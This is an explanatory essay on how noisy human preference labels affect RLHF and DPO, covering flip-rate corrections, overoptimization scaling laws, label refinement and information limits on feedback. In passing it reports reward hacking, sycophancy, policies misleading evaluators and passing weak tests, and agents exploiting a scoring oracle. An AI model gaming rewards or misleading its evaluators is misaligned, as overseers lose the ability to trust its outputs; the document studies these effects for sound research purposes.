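The last column shows an error that more labels don't remove. At a flip rate of 25%, a response that everyone prefers is labeled the better one only 75% of the time, so an ordinary reward model learns a reward gap of at most 1.1. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.47, and a true gap of 3 becomes 0.98. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly but shrinks large differences more than small ones.

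Flipped labels can make a bad trade-off look good. A change that raises the true reward by 0.3 on 90% of prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other 10% makes the policy worse by 0.03 on average. A reward model trained with 25% of its labels flipped would score that change as an improvement of about 0.04.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can undo this distortion by changing the loss, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) showed in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let $L_A$ be the usual DPO loss when the label is A, and $L_B$ the loss when it is B. The corrected losses $\hat L_A$ and $\hat L_B$ have to average out to the usual ones once some labels have flipped:

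$$(1-e)\,\hat L_A + e\,\hat L_B = L_A, \qquad e\,\hat L_A + (1-e)\,\hat L_B = L_B.$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$\hat L_A = \frac{(1-e)\,L_A - e\,L_B}{1-2e},$$

and the same expression with A and B exchanged for $\hat L_B$. At a flip rate of 25%, the corrected loss for an A label is $1.5L_A - 0.5L_B$. If the current reward gap is 1 in A's favor, $L_A$ is 0.31 and $L_B$ is 1.31, so the corrected loss is −0.19 for an A label and 1.81 for a B label. When the true label is A, three quarters of the recorded labels are A, and the average is 0.31, exactly the loss without flips.

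The same correction works for training a reward model. An earlier method, conservative DPO, instead minimizes $(1-e)L_A + eL_B$. This loss discourages extreme confidence, but its average over the label noise does not equal the clean loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues experimented on models that are now obsolete. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, used a separate sentiment classifier's scores as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the preference labels. The average true reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched the result with clean labels. They had first removed pairs with almost equal sentiment, so every remaining pair had a clear right answer.

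Their method assumes one known flip rate for the whole dataset. They chose the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on held-out data. If the true rate is 10% but the developer assumes 25%, a true gap of 1 comes out as 1.9. With the same two rates, if evaluators prefer A 90% of the time, A gets 82% of the labels. The assumed rate allows at most 75%, so training pushes the gap up without limit.

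A single rate also fails when some items are harder to judge than others, which is the more likely situation on complex tasks. Suppose half the pairs are easy and their labels never flip, while the other half are hard and 40% of their labels flip. If a developer corrects every label for the average rate of 20%, a true gap of 1 becomes 2.0 on the easy pairs and 0.3 on the hard ones. Training would then push the policy much harder toward qualities that evaluators see easily than toward equally valuable ones that they tend to miss.

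### How much corruption a reward model tolerates

Wu tested this by reversing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between model replies. Wu randomly reversed the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on the results and tested the models on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The two reward models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2 billion. Both are much smaller than the reward models developers normally use.

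The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. According to fitted curves, the margin halved for DeBERTa when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for Gemma-2 when 32.6% were. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, and didn't reach chance until 50%. A developer who monitored accuracy alone would probably not notice that a tenth of the labels were wrong.

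By the formula above, flipping 16.3% of labels would roughly halve a gap of 3 even in a perfectly fitted model. Halving every gap doesn't change which response scores higher, so the smaller margin is less worrying than it seems. But the models' choices did change. At 10% corruption, DeBERTa chose differently from the version trained on uncorrupted labels on 11.3% of test pairs. Given the small fall in accuracy, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

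Corruption also made the reward models rely more on superficial features. At 50% corruption, when the labels carried no information, the scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length.

Wu then reversed labels on pairs selected by margin instead of at random. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and the model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact, and the model changed its choice on 23%. If people judge small-margin pairs least reliably, ordinary annotation errors could do more damage than random flips at the same rate.

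That result is surprising, because under the Bradley–Terry model a label on a nearly even pair carries little information whichever response it favors, and reversing the labels on the clearest pairs should do the most harm. Wu suggests that the reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. Other researchers would need to reproduce the effect on other data before developers could rely on it.

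In the last part of the experiment, a language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest from up to 64 candidates. Wu then scored the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. Using that same model to pick responses raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%. Every corrupted model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, because the maximum of a larger set is usually higher, so a rising learned reward is no evidence of improvement.

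The "gold" scorer in this test had itself been trained on HH-RLHF labels, so it probably shared many of the crowdworkers' errors. It also favored the uncorrupted reward model, which had learned from the same labels. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers would imply an error rate of about 24% if both groups were equally skilled. The experiment therefore added corruption to labels that already had an unknown error rate.

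Corruption can also go unnoticed outside experiments. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

Other studies disagree about how much flipped preference labels matter. Wu cites a 2024 study in which reward models tolerated random flips below 30–40%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2024 study, in which a 10% increase in the flip rate could lower the trained model's win rate by 30%. The results may differ partly because the first study measured the reward model and the second measured the model trained with it. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still give some bad responses high scores, and training a model to maximize those scores can teach it to produce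 such responses.

### Why optimization magnifies errors

A reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an error. Suppose both vary independently between responses with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 points above average, but on average only half of that is quality. Selecting by true quality alone would give a response about 2.5 points better than average, so the error reduces the possible gain by about 30%.

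In this example, true quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but more slowly. It can fall, an effect called overoptimization, if the reward model greatly overrates a few unusual responses, such as confident nonsense. Those responses are rare at first, but stronger optimization makes the policy produce them more often.

The standard measurements date from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model in place of human evaluators. They treated its scores as the truth, trained other reward models on its labels and then optimized policies against those. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

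$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the true reward peaks when $d$ is about 2.7. By 7.4 it has fallen back to its starting level, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty raised the policy's learned reward at a given distance from its starting point, but did not measurably raise its true reward. In their setup, the penalty could keep the policy from moving too far, much as stopping early would, but it didn't lead the policy to better responses.

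DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for length didn't prevent this rate from declining and may have made the decline worse.

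More recent work connects the safe amount of optimization to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward can be at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2cM)\}}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $c$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they provide no information about the rest. The policy can do no better than pick the highest-reward relevant response it has information about, and the highest of $n$ normally distributed values is about $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above average. The developer should therefore increase $K$ only as fast as the logarithm of $M$.

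To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-N selection reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

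Because the gain grows so slowly with the number of labels, random noise does little harm when a developer has many of them. If a 25% flip rate makes 300,000 labels only as useful as about 75,000 correct ones, a gain proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ falls by only about 6%. But Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to find where each curve peaked, and a developer working on a complex task doesn't have the true reward. They also didn't use human labels or train a policy. The estimate doesn't apply to errors that labelers share.

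### When the demonstrations are unreliable too

If a task is too complex for people to judge well, the demonstrations (example answers) they write for fine-tuning probably contain mistakes too. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when both the judgments and the demonstrations are unreliable.

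In most of the experiments, a small language model stood in for fallible people. It wrote demonstrations and chose between responses, and the researchers used this data to train a larger model. The tasks were school mathematics problems, database queries and instructions that included some unsafe requests. The first two had known answers, so the researchers could measure true performance on them. The models had 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters and are now well out of date.

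Fine-tuning on the small model's demonstrations made the larger model better than its teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. It still did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations. DPO, which was supposed to close this gap, added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse.

DPO improved the same poorly trained starting model when the researchers replaced the small model's comparisons with perfect ones, so the method itself was not at fault. On one version of the mathematics task, accuracy after a round of DPO was 36% when they kept only the 15% of comparisons in which the small model was most confident, and 32% when they used them all.

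With perfect comparisons, a weak KL penalty worked best because it let the model change a lot. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty led to overoptimization, and only a strong one gave any improvement. But a strong penalty also kept the model close to its starting point, so it couldn't unlearn the mistakes it had copied from the demonstrations.

### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead of training the policy on them. Each round of iterative label refinement has six steps:

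1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't train on. On prompts it had trained on, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had memorized.
4. Ask the evaluator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset, starting with those where the evaluator is most confident.
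6. Fine-tune a new model on the revised dataset, starting again from the original pretrained model.

Starting afresh allows large changes without building on the previous model's errors. A wrong comparison does limited damage because it adds one bad answer to the dataset without rewarding the model for producing more extreme versions of it.

Ye and colleagues write that the dataset improves as long as the evaluator picks the better answer more than half the time, but the new answers must also be about as good as the old ones. Suppose the demonstration is wrong and the new answer right in 200 cases, and the reverse in 150. An evaluator who is right 60% of the time fixes 120 mistakes and introduces 60. If only 100 new answers were improvements and 300 were worse, the same evaluator would fix 60 and introduce 120. When the researchers replaced demonstrations without any comparisons, performance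 fell on every task.

The results below are for the mathematics task, with a model of 2 billion parameters supervising one of 7 billion. The two modified versions of DPO are the ones designed for random flips.

| Method | Accuracy after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO (corrected loss) | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
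| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The corrected loss did no better than ordinary DPO. The small model's mistakes came from failures of reasoning and depended on the problem, so a single flip rate described them poorly. Label refinement finished with a modest lead over DPO of about 4 points, and it also did better on the other tasks. The gain was larger when a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one.

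The researchers repeated the comparison of methods with people working under time limits. Online workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations for ordinary instructions, with one to two minutes for each. Other workers then had 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison, and each method received 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. One worker had explained "random forest" as an unmapped forest in nature, and another replaced this with the model's correct description of a machine learning method.

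Label refinement improved the model in both rounds. DPO improved slowly with a strong KL penalty. With a weak one, it improved quickly and then stalled. This pattern resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations but reliable comparisons, and the researchers concluded that people could still compare these answers fairly well in under a minute. The human study is evidence that refinement can fix hurried writing, but it provides little evidence about tasks where people also choose the wrong answer. GPT-4o judged the final models, so its biases may have affected the results.

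Ye and colleagues didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model and PPO, so it also isn't clear that refinement would beat it. If evaluators consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, refinement would gradually fill the dataset with such answers. The limit on replacements would slow this, and a developer could inspect the revised demonstrations before training on them.

### Error rates that differ between items

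Some newer methods keep ordinary preference training but estimate a separate error rate for each item. In Xu and colleagues' version, a small model uses the length of the two responses, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the policy's implied rewards are to predict the chance that the label has been flipped. The policy first learns general patterns from the data, and then training alternates between this model and the policy.

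The method of Xu and colleagues gives less weight to labels that seem wrong. Suppose the policy gives a label a 20% chance of being right, and the label's estimated flip rate is 25%. Ordinary DPO would move the policy towards that label with a weight of 0.8. Robust DPO would use 1.3, because it gives every label more weight and relies on the errors canceling out. Xu and colleagues' method would use 0.23. At an estimated flip rate of 50%, their method gives the label no weight, and above 50% it trains the policy away from it.

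A method that discounts unusual labels is sensible when most labels are right and the mistakes look unusual. On a complex task, however, the unusual label may come from the one evaluator who found a hidden flaw. If everyone else missed the flaw, the policy will have learned from their labels that the flawed response is better, and the method will discount the correct label as a probable mistake.

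Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine the true preference. If A gets 62% of the labels on a pair, the true preference might be 62% with no flips or 73% with a quarter of the labels flipped. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) therefore adds a small set of clean labels, which a developer could get from expert audits or repeated annotation. The method applies to labels on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and allows two error rates for each response: $\mu$, the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and $\nu$, the chance that a bad response gets a good label.

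A small network first guesses $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response. With a good label recorded as $r = 1$ and a bad one as $r = 0$, the method converts each label into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}.$$

If $\mu$ is 0.3 and $\nu$ is 0.1, a good label becomes 1.5 and a bad label becomes −0.17. A truly good response gets a good label 70% of the time, so its estimated labels average 1. Training adjusts the network's outputs until the estimated labels match the clean labels on similar responses as closely as possible. The reward model then trains with a corrected loss like the one in robust DPO, but with separate error rates for each response.

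Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean in three public datasets and corrupted the rest. They used $R^2$ to measure how well the reward models predicted clean test labels. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
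| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement came from estimating separate error rates. The advantage over the best competing method, which also used the clean labels, was small. Policies trained with the CleanRM reward model were also safer. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.79, compared with 0.67 without correction and 0.75 with the best competing method.

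The researchers created the errors, using another model's predictions to set the probability of flipping each response's label. Errors this regular may be easier for a network to learn than those of real evaluators. "Clean" means only that the researchers hadn't altered the labels. The method doesn't yet work for comparisons between two responses, which are the usual data for RLHF.

CleanRM could in principle correct even a mistake that most evaluators make, but a small error in the estimated rates would greatly distort the result. If evaluators approve a persuasive style of answer 95% of the time when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, then $\mu$ is 0.05, $\nu$ is 0.90, and the denominator in the formula is 0.05. The correction therefore magnifies the difference between a good and a bad label 20 times. The network would also need enough clean labels on such answers to learn that evaluators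 approve them almost as often when they are wrong as when they are right.

Those labels take a long time to produce for complex work. For a dataset of 30,000 comparisons, 5% is 1,500 careful judgments. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time. At that rate, 1,500 judgments would take about 2,700 hours, and judgments reliable enough to count as gold labels would probably take longer.

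## Is the limit fundamental?

Correcting labels and repairing demonstrations can reduce the damage from bad feedback. But there is an argument that some limit would remain however good the training method was:

1. An evaluator extracts only a limited amount of information about an output.
2. On a complex task, the model needs more information than that to learn what people want.
3. A label can't carry more of this information than the evaluator extracted.
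4. Collecting more labels doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing.
5. Human feedback therefore limits what the model can learn, whatever algorithm the developer uses.

Each premise is true of some ways of collecting feedback. The conclusion follows only if the model learns what people want from labels alone, and in practice it has other sources of information.

### The information in one label

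One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose either response is equally likely to be the better one, and an evaluator picks the better one with probability $p$ in both cases. Each label then provides

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A perfect evaluator provides 1 bit and a coin toss provides none. At 82% accuracy, the figure inferred earlier from an agreement rate of 71%, a label carries about 0.32 bits. At 76% it carries about 0.20, so a loss of six points in accuracy removes more than a third of the information.

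The professionals in GDPval took over an hour per comparison, so they provided less than a third of a bit of information per hour. Someone who compared a pair of short robot clips every four seconds and was right only 76% of the time would provide about 180 bits per hour, over 500 times as much. Information about robot clips can't replace information about contracts, but the gap shows how much less information people provide per hour when the work they compare is longer.

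At 0.32 bits each, 30,000 expert comparisons of different pairs provide 9,600 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes, about the size of 200 words of plain text. Making the comparisons would take one person about 14 years. Asking three experts about each pair is less efficient, because three independent votes on one pair provide about 0.65 bits in total, compared with 0.96 bits from single votes on three different pairs.

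These figures assume that every pair is equally hard. If half the pairs are obvious and evaluators guess on the rest, their accuracy is 75% and the formula gives 0.19 bits per label. But a developer who knew which pairs were obvious would get a full bit from each of those, or 0.5 bits per label on average. Evaluators could help identify the obvious pairs by reporting how sure they were of each label.

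A binary label also leaves out much of what the evaluator noticed. GDPval's experts wrote detailed reasons for their choices, which Patwardhan and colleagues sorted into categories. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Even a ranking without reasons can carry more information than a single choice, since four responses have 24 possible orders (up to 4.6 bits) and nine have 362,880 (up to 18.5 bits). People can learn only so much from a long report in an hour, but the figure of a third of a bit reflects the binary question they were asked more than how much they understood.

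### From values to judgment to label

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the argument a mathematical form. In Cao's model, what a person truly wants ($U$) shapes an internal judgment ($H$), and the person then expresses that judgment as feedback ($Y$):

$$U \to H \to Y.$$

Information can disappear at either step. An evaluator who wants a secure program may overlook a vulnerability, so their judgment doesn't reflect what they want. Another evaluator may notice the vulnerability but have no way to report it except by choosing A or B.

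The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits what survives both steps:

$$I(U;Y \mid S) \le \min\{I(U;H \mid S),\ I(H;Y \mid S)\}.$$

Here $I(U;Y \mid S)$ is the number of bits the feedback provides about what the person wants (the target), given the context $S$ that the model can already see. The premise that labels can't carry more information than the evaluator extracted is a theorem if the feedback depends on the target only through the evaluator's judgment. In that case, if the judgment contains 3 bits about the target, the feedback contains at most 3 bits, even if the evaluator writes ten pages.

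Cao defines a capacity for each of two steps, forming a judgment and expressing it, as the most information that can pass through that step, and uses the smaller of the two as the capacity of the whole process. Cao expects the limit on judgment to be tighter in most cases. If so, a better way to form opinions would help evaluators more than a better way to express them.

### The Fano lower bound

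Fano's inequality converts a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. Suppose a person might want any of $M$ equally likely things, each requiring a different response, and that acting on the wrong one costs at least $L$. With a capacity of $C$ bits, Cao's bound is

$$\text{expected loss} \ \ge\ L\left(1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right),$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With 1,024 possible targets, $\log_2 M$ is 10. If the capacity is 3 bits and a wrong target costs 1, the expected loss is at least $1 - 4/10$, or 0.6.

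The true loss may be much higher than 0.6. If the 3 bits narrow the 1,024 targets down to 128 equally likely ones, the best guess is right 1 time in 128 and the loss is over 0.99. The loss can get close to 0.6 only when the feedback identifies the exact target about 40% of the time and points to a random wrong one otherwise.

The same formula gives the capacity needed for a chosen level of loss. Reducing the loss to 0.1 with 1,024 targets requires a capacity of at least 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8 bits. With about a million targets, it requires at least 17 bits. Doubling the number of targets adds only 0.9 bits, so a more complicated set of values doesn't need enormously more capacity.

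Cao also gives an upper bound on the loss that depends on the same capacity. It includes a penalty for how far training moves the model, which Cao limits using the capacity and the number of labels. The largest penalty this allows is at least $\sqrt{C/2}$, where $C$ is the capacity in nats, however many labels there are. For 3 bits this is about 1.02. The loss can't exceed 1, so the upper bound provides no information in this example, and the lower bound is the more useful half of the result.

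Cao suggests that once training has used up the labels' information about what people want, further optimization fits quirks of the feedback, which could explain sycophancy and reward hacking. This is an interpretation, not an experimental finding, and Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real evaluators to future work.

### When more labels help

Cao concludes that more labels alone can't lower the bound. This assumes that every label concerns a new target and that the model must act on that target after a single piece of feedback. Labels about other people's wishes therefore provide no information about the current user's. These assumptions fit a user with unusual wishes who leaves one rating. In most RLHF, however, thousands of labels concern the same standard, such as what makes a program reliable.

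If the target instead stays fixed, several independent labels can together exceed the information limit that applies to each one. When each evaluator extracts up to 3 bits about the target, two labels can contain up to 6 bits, which lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.3, and three can contain up to 9 bits, which lowers it to zero. With binary labels at 0.32 bits each, a developer would need at least 32 well-chosen comparisons to obtain all 10 bits.

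Repeated reports of one flawed judgment can't overcome the limit. If an evaluator examines a program once and reports the same judgment 100 times, the reports together contain at most the 3 bits in that judgment, so the bound stays at 0.6. Repetition corrects misclicks but can't reveal anything the evaluator missed.

Most groups of evaluators fall between these cases, because they work separately but share habits. Suppose the 1,024 targets differ in ten yes-or-no features, and no evaluator ever checks one of those features, such as whether a program must handle very large inputs. Enough labels will determine the other nine features, but two possible targets will remain, and the model will pick the wrong one half the time no matter how many more labels the developer collects.

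The labels contain 9 bits, so Cao's formula gives a lower bound on the loss of $1 - 10/10$, or zero, but the actual loss is 0.5. Shared omissions can therefore limit training even when evaluators have plenty of capacity. The developer needs someone to check the tenth feature.

How much harm an omission does depends on the task. The example assigns the full loss of 1 for getting a single feature wrong. If each feature accounted for a tenth of the loss, the missing one would add only 0.05 on average. Similarly, in one of Cao's own constructions, ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, or 21.8 bits, but two orders may differ on only one of the 45 pairs, so the loss from a wrong order may be as small as 1/45. With 3 bits of capacity, the formula then gives a lower bound on the loss of only 0.018, although a different choice of targets might give a stronger bound. A large shortage of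 information can therefore be nearly harmless, though it can be disastrous if the missing feature is a security flaw.

### What the model already knows

The Fano bound assumes that every target is equally likely before any feedback. Pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about good programs, clear writing and what people complain about, so people need to supply only the information the model still lacks. If pretraining narrows 1,024 targets to 16, only 4 bits are missing, and 3 bits of feedback are enough to bring the bound to zero.

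Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a model's weights without counting them toward its length, that length measures the information the model still lacks for the task. They can't compute the shortest program, so they search for short ones made from compressed training data, small changes to the weights or compressed prompts.

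In tests of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Adaptation reportedly often takes just a few kilobytes. By the earlier estimate, 30,000 expert comparisons contain 1.2 kilobytes, so three kilobytes would take at least 75,000 such comparisons and 151 kilobytes would take almost four million.

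These numbers measure the size of the finished program and exclude the data the researchers used to find it, so a developer can't use them to work out how many labels to buy. Models that had only been pretrained could reach strong performance, but sometimes only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, while post-trained models needed far shorter ones. Pretraining therefore makes the skill available, but later training still does much to make it easy to use.

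### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a model outperforms the weaker model that labeled its training data, is more direct evidence that labels don't set a ceiling on performance. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the 2023 experiment that began this work. Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

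Researchers measure this with the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the same model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% when trained on correct labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5.

The 2023 models are long out of date, and researchers have since obtained much larger gains. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own methods, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

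In one of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, the extra information comes from the student's own opinion. The method combines that opinion with the teacher's weak label, weighting the two by an estimate of how reliable the teacher is on that kind of item. Suppose the student initially gives response A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such items, A still has a 73% chance of being better, so the method keeps A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 31% and the method switches to B.

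The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score calculated from those labels. A developer working on a complex task would lack such scores, which the agents used to learn which methods worked. The agents also found shortcuts, such as relying on the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was often correct.

The methods didn't transfer reliably either. The best one also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code, where the student's own predictions were much weaker. The method described above gained only 0.5 points when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The model's initial predictions about the responses were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they extracted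 those predictions badly, because they asked for an immediate choice between A and B without letting the model reason first.

Theory also suggests that the gains depend on the conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes simple two-layer networks and finds cases where the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, and others where the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. In the squared cases, cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. In other theoretical work, a larger student network, stronger constraints on what the student can learn, or stopping training early can each keep the student from copying the teacher's mistakes while it still learns the general pattern.

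A student model is more likely to copy an evaluator's consistent errors, such as approving confident mistakes, than its random ones, so two equally accurate evaluators can differ in how much they help the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that an evaluator's value depends on which errors the student inherits, and that developers need some trusted labels to determine this because unlabeled data isn't enough. Its experiments use only synthetic data. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when a model later meets data unlike its training data, and that weakly supervised models usually still perform worse than those trained on correct labels.

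A strong model can therefore learn more than its evaluators know, but this works best when the model already understands the task and the evaluators' mistakes are hard to learn. When human evaluators share a blind spot, their mistakes are easy to learn. Most of these experiments also used a weak model as the teacher, and its errors may not resemble people's.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

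Evaluators can often recognize good work that they couldn't have produced. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute. If professional work were also this much easier to check than to produce, evaluators could supervise models considerably more capable than themselves.

In GDPval, checking work takes less time than doing it. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, while a first review took 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a workflow in which an expert reviews a model's attempt and does the task themselves if the attempt isn't good enough. With those average times, trying the model once per task saves time overall if the expert accepts more than about 26% of the attempts. But this calculation counts every accepted attempt as a success, including any whose flaws the expert missed.

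In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) say that one of RLHF's main advantages is that good behavior is relatively easy to recognize. They also cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The model is obsolete, but the result concerns human readers, who may well find errors harder to spot in more fluent summaries.

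Checking an answer is much easier when someone has already pointed to a problem, but may be no easier than producing the answer when the evaluator must rule out every problem. A reviewer can confirm a reported bug by running the program on one input, but may have to consider every input to confirm that there are no bugs. Checking can even take longer than producing. A writer can invent a market figure in seconds, and a reviewer may need an hour to discover that no source supports it.

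### Better judgments and other evidence

Cao's model allows an evaluator's capacity to increase. In the example with 1,024 targets, raising the capacity of each judgment from 3 bits to 8 lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.1. Evaluators might reach 8 bits with more time, testing tools or a way to divide the work into parts they can check. Cao recommends that developers measure capacity, increase it and decide which judgments to use it for.

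A developer can run a program and record whether it works without relying on anyone's judgment of the code, so the limit on that judgment doesn't apply. But people still decide what to test. In the 2024 programming experiment described earlier, a reward based on two easy tests produced programs that passed the tests and misled the students. Other outcomes, such as whether a market strategy succeeds, take years to observe and depend on much besides the quality of the advice.

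A better optimizer can't supply information that all these sources lack. In *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, Makrehchi (2025) considers a computer that tries every possible set of labels for unlabeled data and keeps the set whose resulting model performs best on a small labeled sample. With two possible labels per item, 100 items have $2^{100}$ possible sets of labels. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more items in the same time. Makrehchi concludes that fast computation doesn't remove the need for informative labels or prior knowledge.

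The training method affects how much of the available information the model learns. For example, iterative label refinement gained more than DPO did from the same unreliable comparisons. The conclusion that feedback limits training "whatever the optimizer" therefore holds only for information that no source contains.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF and classify 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental, a distinction they call "soft". Developers could address a tractable problem by improving RLHF, but overcoming a fundamental one would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Calling a problem fundamental is therefore a weaker claim than saying that no method can solve it. Six of the problems are especially relevant to complex tasks.

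| Problem | Classification in 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People make simple mistakes | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks reduce them |
| Evaluators see only part of the evidence | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy observed |
| Better feedback costs more | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This is a limit of AI alignment in general |
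| People can be misled | Fundamental | People are fallible, especially when a policy learns to exploit their mistakes |
| People can't evaluate difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |

The classification of simple mistakes still holds for random errors. Casper and colleagues noted that evaluators' mistakes can also be correlated, and quality checks don't reduce correlated mistakes if the checkers share the evaluators' blind spots.

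The problem of missing evidence is tractable only when evaluators can absorb what the developer shows them. Showing them an agent's commands as well as its log can remove the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues described. But if the full record runs to thousands of pages, an evaluator with an hour will still see only part of it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that limited time can have the same effect as hidden evidence. On long tasks, this tractable problem therefore becomes the fundamental problem of evaluating difficult work.

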